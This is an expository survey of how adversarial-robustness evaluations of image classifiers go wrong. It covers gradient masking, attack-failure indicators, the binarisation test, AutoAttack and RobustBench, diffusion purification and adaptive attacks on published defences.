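Even when a warning sign of a weak attack appears, it can be hard to interpret. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. Ten steps of PGD lowered its mean average precision, a standard accuracy measure, from 0.528 to 0.042. A stronger optimiser with 100 steps left it slightly higher, at 0.056. Kang and Baek acknowledge that this looks like obfuscated gradients, but argue that the gradients are informative, partly because transfer attacks had no effect.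 The failure of a weak transfer attack is poor evidence for that. A better explanation is that the attack was minimising the detector's confidence, not its accuracy. The stronger optimiser reduced confidence more, removing 89% of detections compared with 29%, but reducing confidence was a poor proxy for reducing mean average precision.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a study of quantum attention models, uses such checks more cautiously. Failing any of four checks blocks a claim of robustness, and all 50 rows of results pass. However, the study runs the checks on only one example per row, and one check can hardly fail. That check requires the attack's loss to rise with the budget, but the curve it tests carries the best result from each smaller budget over to the larger ones. When the attack ran separately at each budget, the loss rose consistently in only 35 of 40 distinct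 rows.

### Watching the attack run

An evaluator can look for faults in the attack instead of comparing final scores. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) lists six ways a gradient attack can fail, with an automatic indicator and a repair for each.

| Failure | Indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | The gradient is zero or cannot be computed | BPDA |
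| Stochastic gradients | The loss varies sharply between neighbouring points | EOT |
| Implementation error | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that isn't one | Return the best image found |
| Attack has not converged | The loss is still improving at the end | More steps or a different step size |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | The example fools a substitute but not the real model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
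| Attack cannot reach a wrong answer | An attack with an unlimited budget fails | Change the loss |

Two of the indicators need a threshold. To detect an unstable loss, Pintor and colleagues draw $s = 100$ random points within an $\ell_2$ distance of 0.001 from the image and compute

$$V(x) = \min\!\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\; 1\right),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss at the image and $L_i$ the loss at each random point. A value of 10% or more triggers the indicator. To detect an unfinished attack that minimises its loss, they track the lowest loss found so far, $\hat{L}$, and compare its improvement over the last $k = 10$ of $n$ steps with its whole range:

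$$D(x) = \frac{|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-k)}|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}}.$$

A value of 1% or more means that the attack needs longer or a better step size.

PGD code in four popular attack libraries mistakenly returned the last image in the search, even when an earlier one had fooled the model. Keeping the best image instead fixes the error without a new attack.

The evaluator first checks for shattered and stochastic gradients on a few images and makes any repairs, because a full run with useless gradients would be wasted. After running the attack on all the images, the evaluator checks whether the attack returned the right image, converged and fooled the real model. If these checks find no problems and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries an unlimited budget. Choosing the right repair still takes judgement when the attack ignores part of a defence or needs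 a new loss.

Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The repaired attacks cut accuracy from 95% to 1% for defensive distillation, from 67% to 9% for k-Winners-Take-All, and from 75% to 3% for a classifier that can reject suspicious inputs. On k-Winners-Take-All, two indicators still showed problems after the repairs, so its true robust accuracy was probably below 9%. The two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one, triggered none of the indicators.

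Pintor and colleagues also attacked six more recent robust models with two automated versions of PGD. Both attacks failed on some images for every model, even with an unlimited budget, so they called all six evaluations unreliable. That judgement may be too strong if it means that the scores are far too high. One of the six was a network trained with extra unlabelled data, on which the unlimited attacks failed for three or four images out of ten. Gomes reduced a network trained by the same method to 0% accuracy with a plain unlimited PGD attack. At the ordinary budget of 8/255, the automated attacks left 59% and 55% accuracy in Pintor and colleagues' tests, and AutoAttack left 57% in Gomes's. The indicator detected a real fault in the unlimited attack, but there is no sign that this fault inflated the score at the ordinary budget by much.

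A stronger attack may still succeed even if no indicator triggers. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bugs but cannot show that a program has none.

### Measuring masking by degree

Masking can be slight or severe, but the warning signs are yes-or-no tests, so Gomes tested several continuous measures. One is the average cosine similarity between the changes that FGSM and PGD make to an image, which is high if the initial gradient points in a useful direction. A related measure, PGD collinearity, compares the changes after successive PGD steps and is low if the attack keeps changing direction. Linearisation error is the relative difference between a logit's actual value at a nearby point and the value predicted from its gradient.

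| Network | FGSM–PGD similarity at 8/255 | Linearisation error at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Feature scattering | 0.48 | 2.01 |
| Gradient clipping | 0.12 | 4.63 |
| FGSM training, after catastrophic overfitting | 0.07 | 3.37 |
| Undefended, 20 epochs of training | 0.29 | 5.35 |
| Undefended, 100 epochs of training | 0.06 | 3.85 |

Gomes considers FGSM–PGD similarity and PGD collinearity the best of these measures. They are quick to compute, and across the networks they track the gap between FGSM and AutoAttack. But the undefended network after 100 epochs has about the same similarity as the one that suffered catastrophic overfitting. PGD reduces the accuracy of both to 0%, so neither has a misleading PGD score. Low similarity shows that a single gradient step is unreliable, but an attack with more steps may still succeed. Feature scattering has a much higher similarity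 than either network, yet its PGD score is far too high.

Gomes notes that the measures also depend on the architecture, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same kind for comparison. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) reports a similar difficulty in a small study of clothing images. Two adversarially trained networks had substantially different robust accuracies, but their loss curves and the alignment of their gradients during PGD looked much the same. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished them better, but this count depends directly on whether and when the attack succeeds.

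Newer screening tools also miss cases. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes one that checks, among other things, whether an attack has reached a point where no small allowed step would raise the loss. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations it flags have masked gradients, so about 8% of the flags are false alarms. This figure doesn't measure how many masked models the tool fails to flag.

### Planting an adversarial example

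These methods all detect signs of a weak attack. Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack directly by running it on a version of the defended model that they have deliberately made vulnerable. If the attack cannot find an adversarial example there, its failure on the original model is not evidence of robustness.

They call this the binarisation test, because the modified model has only two classes. Most image classifiers consist of a feature extractor $f^*$, which is every layer except the last, followed by a linear layer that turns the features into logits. The test keeps $f^*$, where most defences do their work, and replaces the last layer. For each test image $x_c$, it goes as follows:

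1. Draw random points inside the perturbation budget, usually 999 of them, and add $x_c$ itself. These are the inner points.
2. Draw a boundary point $x_b$ that uses the full budget, by moving every pixel value up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random.
3. Compute the features of all these points and train a new linear layer $g$ to put the inner points in class 0 and the boundary point in class 1. If $g$ cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
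4. Rescale the weights of $g$ so that its logits have the same range as the original model's. Without this step, the test could remove the numerical problems that very large logits cause.
5. Run the original attack on the new classifier $h = g \circ f^*$, starting from $x_c$, and record whether it finds an allowed image in class 1.

The modified classifier satisfies

$$h(x_c) = 0, \qquad h(x_b) = 1, \qquad \|x_b - x_c\|_\infty = \varepsilon,$$

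so $x_b$ is an adversarial example for $x_c$. Because this holds for every image in the test, the robust accuracy of the modified classifiers is exactly zero. Any accuracy that remains under attack is the attack's error. In Uesato and colleagues' terms, the test gives the exact obscurity of the modified classifiers to the attack.

The result also depends on how hard the planted example is to find. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore run a random search with a similar number of tries. If the random search does nearly as well as the attack, the test is too easy to show anything. They make the test harder by adding inner points or moving the decision boundary closer to $x_b$, which shrinks the region of class 1.

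If a defense uses a detector, an attack has to pass two versions of the test, because it must fool the classifier and also avoid detection. In the regular version, the planted example is one that the detector accepts. But the detector may reject very little in the new two-class problem, so an attack that ignores the detector could still pass. The inverted version requires the attack to find an example that the detector rejects.

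### What the test found

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 images and requiring each attack to succeed on at least 95% of them. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

One of these two defences trains a network with guidance from a teacher model. The original attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. The evaluation code let the network's batch normalisation statistics change, which altered the model during the attack. Holding the statistics constant and increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75 raised the test score to 100%. The corrected attack also reduced the defence's robust accuracy from the reported 60.15% to at most 1%.

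The other is a detector whose original attack targeted only the classifier. That attack scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. Zimmermann and colleagues built an attack that also made the altered image's features resemble those of an ordinary image, so that the detector would accept it. The new attack scored 99%, and robust accuracy fell from 99% to under 12%.

For four other defences, even the improved attacks failed the test. They had still produced real adversarial examples and drastically lowered the measured robustness, so a successful attack remains valid even if it scores poorly on the test. A poor score suggests that a better attack might lower the measured robustness further.

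Two flawed evaluations passed the binarisation test. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the label the model predicted instead of the correct one. If the model had already misclassified an image, the attack could correct the mistake. The test could not reveal this flaw because its modified classifiers always label the original image correctly, so the predicted and correct labels are the same. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this to software in which every part works but one part calls another with the wrong settings.

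The other flawed evaluation was of feature scattering, the defence that also showed almost none of the usual warning signs in Gomes's experiments. The test was too easy, since random search found the planted example more than 75% of the time, even with 9,999 inner points, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not lower that rate further.

The test can also be too hard. If a planted example is harder to find than the original model's adversarial examples, even a good attack fails. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with a hard version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. Easing the test makes a weak attack more likely to pass too, so the comparison with random search is essential.

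They describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for trusting a claim of robustness. A score of 100% shows that the attack can find the examples the evaluator planted, but turning that into a level of confidence about the original model takes further assumptions. The original may have adversarial examples of a kind the attack cannot find. It may also mask its gradients in a part that the test has replaced. Suppose a defence rounds its logits, as in the staircase example, and an evaluator forgets to round the logits of the new last layer. PGD then has a usable gradient on the modified model and could pass the test easily, but its gradient on the real defence is still zero.

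## Does a standard set of attacks solve the problem?

Many of the failed evaluations described so far came from simple mistakes, such as a poor step size, a loss that saturates, or using one attack where several were needed. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) found such mistakes even in papers that tried to follow published guidelines. Croce and Hein attributed them to the lack of any procedure that worked without being tuned to each new defence, and built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning.

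### How AutoAttack works

Ordinary PGD uses a fixed step size. Large steps explore the allowed range quickly but overshoot, while small steps can get stuck on the nearest peak of the loss. Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step of $2\varepsilon$, enough to cross the whole allowed range, and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it didn't do so at the last checkpoint and the highest loss found hasn't increased since then. After halving, it continues from the image with the highest loss so far.

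AutoAttack runs APGD once with cross-entropy, whose gradient can vanish when a model is very confident, and again with the difference of logits ratio (DLR). In its basic form, this loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. If the correct class has a logit of 5 and the next two have 4 and 1, the DLR loss is $-1/4$. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives $-100/400$, which is the same, so large logits like those of defensive distillation don't weaken this attack. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that aims at up to nine wrong classes in turn.

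Changing the loss mattered more than adapting the step size. Across 43 models, the best fixed setting of PGD with cross-entropy reduced average accuracy to 54.8%. APGD reduced it to 54.0% with cross-entropy and to 48.5% with DLR.

FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and succeeds if that change is within the budget. The fourth, Square, is a black-box attack that makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries per image. If a defence rounded its logits, as in the staircase example, the three gradient attacks would have no useful gradient. Square could probably still succeed, because many of its changes would move the logits by more than one step of the staircase.

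An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

### The published scores, measured again

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, whose designers had used 200-step PGD with 180 restarts, and there the two figures differed by only 0.03 points. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for eight of those. They also ran nine tests on randomised defences, averaging gradients over 20 draws. Accuracy fell in all nine, and by more than 10 points in seven.

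These results for four CIFAR-10 models, with a budget of about 8/255, show why the set needs different kinds of attack:

| Defence | Published | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.4% | 37.3% | 38.5% | 59.1% | 36.6% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |
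| Jacobian regularisation | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |

Square was the weakest attack on two of these models and the strongest on k-Winners-Take-All, where FAB found no adversarial examples. APGD with DLR was the most reliable overall, never more than 12 points behind the best attack. APGD with cross-entropy was 89 points behind on one network.

AutoAttack reduced one handwritten-digit network's accuracy to 93.96%. A verifier had proved that at least 93.32% of the test images were robust, so AutoAttack overestimated the network's robust accuracy by at most 0.64 percentage points. But this network was trained to be easy to certify, and most networks have no such lower bound.

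Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences and did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues used AutoAttack to rank models publicly in *RobustBench*, which had evaluated more than 120 models by the time of its conference paper. To keep the scores reliable, *RobustBench* generally accepts only models that have nonzero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and don't run an optimisation loop when they classify an image. Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often only make gradient attacks harder, unless they come with a proof of robustness.

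RobustBench's maintainers also accept results from attacks other than AutoAttack and list the lowest accuracy anyone has found. Around the end of 2020, the leading CIFAR-10 network had 65.88% accuracy under AutoAttack and 65.87% under its designers' own attack, so RobustBench listed 65.87%.

In May 2026, the best CIFAR-10 network in RobustBench's collection had 73.71% accuracy under attack at a budget of 8/255, and 93.68% on unaltered images. The runner-up had 73.10% under attack. Both networks date from 2024. An ordinary network of a similar type has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

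### A front end that blocks gradient attacks

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) describe a model they accidentally found whose robustness AutoAttack badly overestimates. They put a small denoising network in front of a classifier. The denoiser has a skip connection, a direct path from its input to its output, so it can easily pass an image on almost unchanged. They froze the classifier and trained the denoiser on PGD examples for at most one epoch, with a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$.

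Every part of this design is differentiable, and skip connections normally help gradients flow, so the design should not damage the gradient. Yet on CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 with this front end had 91% accuracy on unaltered images, 88% under 50-step PGD, and 75% under AutoAttack's gradient attacks. BPDA, which treated the front end as having slope 1, reduced accuracy to 0%.

Square reduced it to 1%, so the full AutoAttack would have exposed this model. Boytsov and colleagues then built three such models and had the system pick one at random for each query. The scores were most misleading when the classifiers behind the front ends had been adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. The attacks in this table have a budget of 8/255, and the second and third columns each add attacks to those before them.

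| Model | No attack | Gradient attacks | Gradient attacks and Square | Tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a front end | 95.2% | 92.4% | 41.0% | 15.2% |
| Random choice among three | 94.4% | 92.4% | 90.8% | 18.2% |

Because the front end barely changes an image, the tailored attack ran APGD on the classifier without it and gave the resulting images to the complete system. On the 500 images tested, AutoAttack had overestimated the randomised ensemble's robust accuracy by at least 72 percentage points. For comparison, the best RobustBench score at the time was about 71%.

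Neither masking nor randomness alone was enough to defeat AutoAttack. Square found the single model's errors despite its masked gradients. Against randomised ensembles of three different architectures without front ends, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to between 29% and 47%, compared with about 65% for plain PGD. When masking and randomness were combined, the gradient attacks had no useful gradient. Square probably failed because it compares the model's outputs before and after each change to the input, and if each query goes to a different model, the difference may have little to do with the change.

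RobustBench would not have accepted this ensemble, but anyone can run AutoAttack on a randomised model. The software then prints what Boytsov and colleagues call an "easy-to-miss warning" and suggests AutoAttack's version for randomised models, which leaves out the Square attack. A model can also be random by mistake, for example if someone leaves it in training mode with dropout, which switches off units at random.

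### Diffusion purification

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN had tried to remove adversarial changes with a generative model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, revived this idea with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Their system, DiffPure, first adds noise to the input,

$$x_{\text{noisy}} = \sqrt{\alpha}\, x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\, n,$$

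where $n$ is random Gaussian noise and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The diffusion model then removes the noise, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the noise in each pixel has a standard deviation about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of ordinary and adversarial images never move further apart as noise increases. This does not show that the distributions are close enough at the noise level DiffPure uses, and more noise also erases the image's content. The main evidence for DiffPure was therefore its accuracy under attack. Nie and colleagues reported up to 5.44 points more accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack than adversarial training achieved. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) lists DiffPure's accuracy as 70.0%.

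Backpropagating through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to store each step's intermediate results. Nie and colleagues avoided this with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second equation backwards through the process. This gives the correct gradient in theory, but numerical errors in the solver can make it inaccurate.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced the adjoint method with ordinary backpropagation through a shortened purifier, which fits in memory because it removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps. The attacker computes the gradient on the short version and uses it to attack the full one. With PGD and EOT, this attack lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. The accuracy of GDMP, a purifier that uses the original input to guide the denoising,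 fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under this attack.

BPDA had been the usual test for such purifiers, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains why it works poorly on them. Diffusion purifiers change even clean images much more than JPEG compression and simple filters do, so BPDA's slope of 1 approximates them poorly.

AutoAttack was also weaker than PGD with EOT against purifiers, the reverse of the usual order. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) lists nearly equal scores under AutoAttack for an adversarially trained network (66.10%) and DiffPure (66.06%). Under PGD, the network scores 68.66% and DiffPure 51.13%. The same comparison includes a 2024 purifier that scores 79.10% under AutoAttack, higher than any network in RobustBench's collection, but only 48.83% under PGD.

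### Correcting the gradients and the counting

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) reports further errors in the gradients that earlier attacks used. Some attacks averaged too few random draws. A rounding error in a common software library could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. For guided purifiers such as GDMP, earlier code left out the part of the gradient that passes through the guidance.

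They also objected to how evaluators decided whether an attack had succeeded. Most purified the final adversarial image once and checked the label. Suppose an image fools the system on one purification in five. A single check then counts it as robust 80% of the time. An attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

If the defender purifies the image ten times and takes a majority vote, the wrong label gets six or more votes less than 1% of the time. The same image can look fairly robust, very vulnerable or almost perfectly safe, so the threat model must state how many tries an attacker gets. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) had also warned in *DiffHammer* that a single check understates the risk from an attacker who resubmits the image.

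These scores are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The two teams used different images and classifiers, so small differences between the scores mean little.

| Attack | Accuracy | Tested by |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% | Lee and Kim |
| AutoAttack | 63.60% | Lee and Kim |
| PGD with EOT, gradients from the shortened purifier | 46.84% | Lee and Kim |
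| AutoAttack, corrected gradients, majority vote of ten | 39.45% | Kassis and colleagues |
| AutoAttack, corrected gradients, any failure in ten | 17.19% | Kassis and colleagues |

The last figure comes from a strict test of the defence, because the attack purified the input ten times at each of up to 100 steps and stopped at the first wrong label. The majority-vote figure is still more than 30 points below the 70% listed for DiffPure, so the strictness of the test explains only part of the drop.

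Researchers disagree about how best to attack such purifiers. Wang and colleagues think that averaging gradients over all random draws can mislead the attack, so they concentrate on the draws most likely to fail. Kassis and colleagues reran this method with their corrected gradients. Under a majority vote, it beat ordinary averaging on DiffPure by only three images out of 256 and did worse on GDMP, leaving 25.4% accuracy compared with 16.8% for averaging. This suggests that the main problem had been faulty gradients rather than averaging.

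The accuracy that remained under majority voting may depend largely on randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tested purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws and concluded that the purifiers do little to remove adversarial changes and mainly make it hard to find a direction that works for every draw.

Kassis and colleagues therefore built an attack whose changes survive the noise. It learns a separate smoothing filter for each pixel, which spreads changes over neighbouring pixels. It also limits a measure of visible difference instead of a norm. Even with majority voting, DiffPure and GDMP kept at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 0.39% on ImageNet. This result undermines the hope that purification would stop every kind of attack, but it does not lower the $\ell_\infty$ scores, because the changes can exceed 8/255.

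### A purifier that reports surviving DiffBreak

*TARO* (Wesego and Rooshenas, 2026) reports much better results against the same low-frequency attack. Higher noise removes more of the attack but also more detail, so its purifier denoises the image at several noise levels. It combines the results into a target, moves the image towards it, and repeats. A hybrid version also uses a model of adversarial changes, trained on examples of attacks. The hybrid kept 90.1% accuracy under this attack, while a version of DiffPure kept 0%.

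They ran this test on only 64 images, in three trials, so the 95% interval for a single trial is about seven points either way. The attack averaged 20 random draws, while Kassis and colleagues used 128 on CIFAR-10. Neither the small sample nor the smaller number of draws could explain a gap of 90 points, but the attack may still be too weak for a defence with TARO's optimisation loop.

Other results are a reason for caution about the version without the learned attack model. Its accuracy at 8/255 was 88.3% under PGD with EOT, which used a one-step approximation of the purifier's gradient. Under AutoAttack with gradients through the whole purification process, its accuracy was 71.1% on 128 images. The hybrid did better in that test, at 87.5%.

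Plain TARO's results also differ oddly between norms. It scored 88.3% with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 but 69.2% with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, while all the other purifiers in the comparison did better with the $\ell_2$ budget. Wesego and Rooshenas attribute TARO's drop to the smoother changes that $\ell_2$ attacks make. It could also mean that their $\ell_\infty$ attack missed many adversarial examples.

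They did check for one kind of masking. TARO treats its target as fixed while updating the image, which might block the attacker's gradient. Removing this feature lowered accuracy from 88.3% to 86.5%, so it accounts for little of the score. Because the purifier itself uses gradients, an attack on it needs second-order gradients. They warn that leaving these out can severely inflate measured robustness.

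### Ensemble everything everywhere

AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of another recent defence, Ensemble everything everywhere, by about 50 points. The defence gives a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and makes predictions from several of the classifier's layers. A rule called CrossMax combines these predictions. It rescales the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes the third-highest score for each class across the layers.

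The defence seemed promising because its gradients looked meaningful. An attack that starts from a blank image and aims for "cat" produces cat-like features, as it often does with robust networks. But *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found severe gradient masking. The original attack passed the binarisation test, which plants an adversarial example for the attack to find, on only 60% of images. The attackers then strengthened PGD in stages, with a budget of 8/255 and 100 test images from each dataset:

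| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples built with a plain average instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps and draws, different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax during the attack made the biggest difference on both datasets. The adversarial examples this produced still fooled the real defence, so CrossMax had mostly been making errors harder to find. Every technique in the table was already known, and the attackers concluded that breaking a defence now takes careful use of existing ideas rather than new ones.

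They had made a serious mistake of their own in an earlier version of their paper. They ran the attack in several stages and measured each stage's changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after ten stages a pixel could have moved by 80/255, ten times the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's designers, found the bug. The corrected attack saves its images to disk, and a separate program checks them against the original images and runs the defence on them.

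### Designing to the standard

This bug is a good argument for shared software. AutoAttack prints the largest change it made to any pixel, so an evaluator who saw 0.314 instead of 0.031 would notice the error. A common test also makes scores easier to compare. Before AutoAttack, feature scattering could appear to beat PGD training, with a reported score of 60.6% against 47.0%. When both face the same attacks, feature scattering scores more than seven points lower.

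These benefits are greatest for the models RobustBench accepts. The front-end ensemble, DiffPure, TARO and ensemble everything everywhere use randomness, which RobustBench's rules exclude. For adversarially trained networks that follow the rules, designers' own attacks have sometimes lowered AutoAttack's score by only a few hundredths of a point. Even so, the rules don't guarantee a reliable score. Boytsov and colleagues point out that Tramèr and colleagues reduced several models to nearly zero accuracy after AutoAttack had overestimated their robustness.

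A fixed test also influences what people design. AutoAttack is a static attack, because it runs the same four searches whatever the defence. If a team trains 20 variants of a model and publishes the one with the highest AutoAttack score, that variant may be the most robust, or it may be the one on which these four searches work worst. This can happen without anyone cheating. Boytsov and colleagues got their 90.8% without trying to defeat AutoAttack, from a brief training run that they could reproduce on three datasets.

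Croce and colleagues invite outside attacks to prevent "overadaptation" to AutoAttack. According to an earlier version of the RobustBench site, robustness could be estimated accurately without adaptive attacks if the models were restricted. The later version changes this to "mostly without" them, but still lists as drawbacks that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and are "not standardized by definition". Because they are not standardized, a designer also cannot tune a defence to them in advance.

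## Why does each defence need its own attack, and can that work be automated?

No fixed attack can handle every way a defence might interfere with it, so researchers now expect evaluators to design an attack around the defence they are testing. Hardly any papers on defences included such an attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen recent defences to find out whether the results had become trustworthy. All thirteen did much worse than their designers had reported.

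### How they chose the thirteen

All thirteen papers had passed peer review at one of three leading machine-learning conferences. Tramèr and colleagues wanted each defence to illustrate a different idea, so if they expected two to fail for the same reason, they picked only one. They reported on every defence they had selected, including a few that turned out to fail in similar ways. The result shows that peer review and an attempt at an adaptive attack are not enough to establish that a defence is robust. Because the thirteen are not a random sample, we can't use the result to estimate what share of all published defences would fail.

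Most of the original papers had made such an attempt, though Tramèr and colleagues found no explicit adaptive analysis in at least three. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues partly blamed papers like their own earlier ones, which usually described only the attack that finally worked and left out how anyone had found it or what had failed first.

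The successful attacks used only well-known tools and were simpler than the ones in the original papers. Twelve of the thirteen defence teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

Not every attack reduced accuracy to zero, nor was that the aim. One defence, Mixup Inference, blends each input with other images and averages the network's outputs. Its designers reported about 57% accuracy under their adaptive attack, which averaged the results of several weak attacks. Running ordinary PGD through the whole blending process reduced this to 43.9%. The underlying network, which already had a form of adversarial training, scored 42.5% without blending, so the defence added almost nothing.

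### Six recurring themes

Tramèr and colleagues group their lessons into six themes and also give the general advice to keep attacks simple. Most of the defences illustrate more than one theme.

| Theme | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack the whole defence | A classifier that compresses each image of a digit first | Changing 14.8 pixels (median) fools it, against 15 for an undefended network |
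| Find the parts that matter | A generative classifier whose score adds up four terms | Attacking the one important term cuts accuracy to under 5% |
| Adapt the objective | A classifier that picks the class centre nearest to the image's features | Aiming at the centres directly cuts accuracy from 24% to under 0.5% |
| Use a consistent loss | The Odds are Odd, a detector | Detection falls from 71.4% to 0% |
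| Try other search methods and settings | An ensemble trained to make diverse predictions | Accuracy falls from 48.4% to 0% |
| Use a strong attack in adversarial training | k-Winners-Take-All | Accuracy falls from 50.0% to 0.16% |

The diverse ensemble shows how much an attack's success depends on ordinary settings. The ensemble's designers had run many attacks, but three of them were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too. They had also stopped these three after 10 steps. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, and repeating the attack three times brought it to 7%. Tramèr and colleagues then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original. This cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times brought accuracy to zero.

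k-Winners-Take-All, the last example in the table, made adversarial training less effective, as thermometer encoding had, because the attack used in training was too weak.

### A loss that is hard to optimise and a loss that is inconsistent

A gradient attack searches for the allowed image with the highest loss, on the assumption that the model will misclassify it. This can fail in two ways. First, the loss can be hard to optimise, which is the problem obfuscated gradients cause. The highest-loss image may well be an adversarial example, but the search can't reach it. Second, the loss can be inconsistent, so that even the image with the highest loss is one the model classifies correctly. More steps and better gradients won't fix this second problem, because maximising an inconsistent loss doesn't reliably lead to a misclassified image.

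Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a strictly stronger attack. Cross-entropy does not quite meet this standard when there are more than two classes. Suppose an attacker can reach only two images, and the model has ten classes:

| | Probability of correct class | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.20 | Right |
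| Image B | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.80 | Wrong |

A perfect optimiser returns image A, because its loss is higher, and reports that the attack failed. The margin loss

$$L(x) = \max_{i \ne y} z(x)_i - z(x)_y$$

is $-1.35$ for image A and $0.20$ for image B. It is positive exactly when some wrong class has the highest logit, so its maximum is an adversarial example whenever one exists.

An inconsistent loss is a problem only if the attack fails. The defence EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that compute at different numerical precisions. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the average of the three networks' probabilities. They knew this loss was inconsistent, because an image can raise the average probability of a wrong class by completely fooling one network while the other two outvote it. The attack still cut accuracy to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, whereas the designers had reported 13.5%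 at the much larger budget of 0.1.

### k-Winners-Take-All

k-Winners-Take-All was designed to mask its gradients by making the output jump when an image changes slightly. The k-Winners-Take-All paper reported that, under attacks with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 13.1% for an otherwise ordinary network using the defence and 50.0% for one that was also adversarially trained.

The designers had tried gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps, and transfer attacks from a separately trained copy of the network. They considered transfer the strongest black-box attack, but Tramèr and colleagues disagreed. Two networks with the same design can differ greatly inside if they start from different random weights. Even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so they usually can't disprove a claim of 50% accuracy or less. The designers had not tried any attack that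 queries the defended network itself and works from its outputs.

The gradient at a single point is useless here, but the trend over a wider region is not. Take a function that is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 otherwise. Its slope is zero on both sides of the jump. If we average it over random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, we get

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[f(x + \sigma u)\big] = \Phi(x/\sigma),$$

where $u$ is a standard normal variable and $\Phi$ is its cumulative distribution function. This curve rises smoothly everywhere. One standard deviation away from the jump, its slope is still $0.24/\sigma$, so an attacker can tell which way the jump lies.

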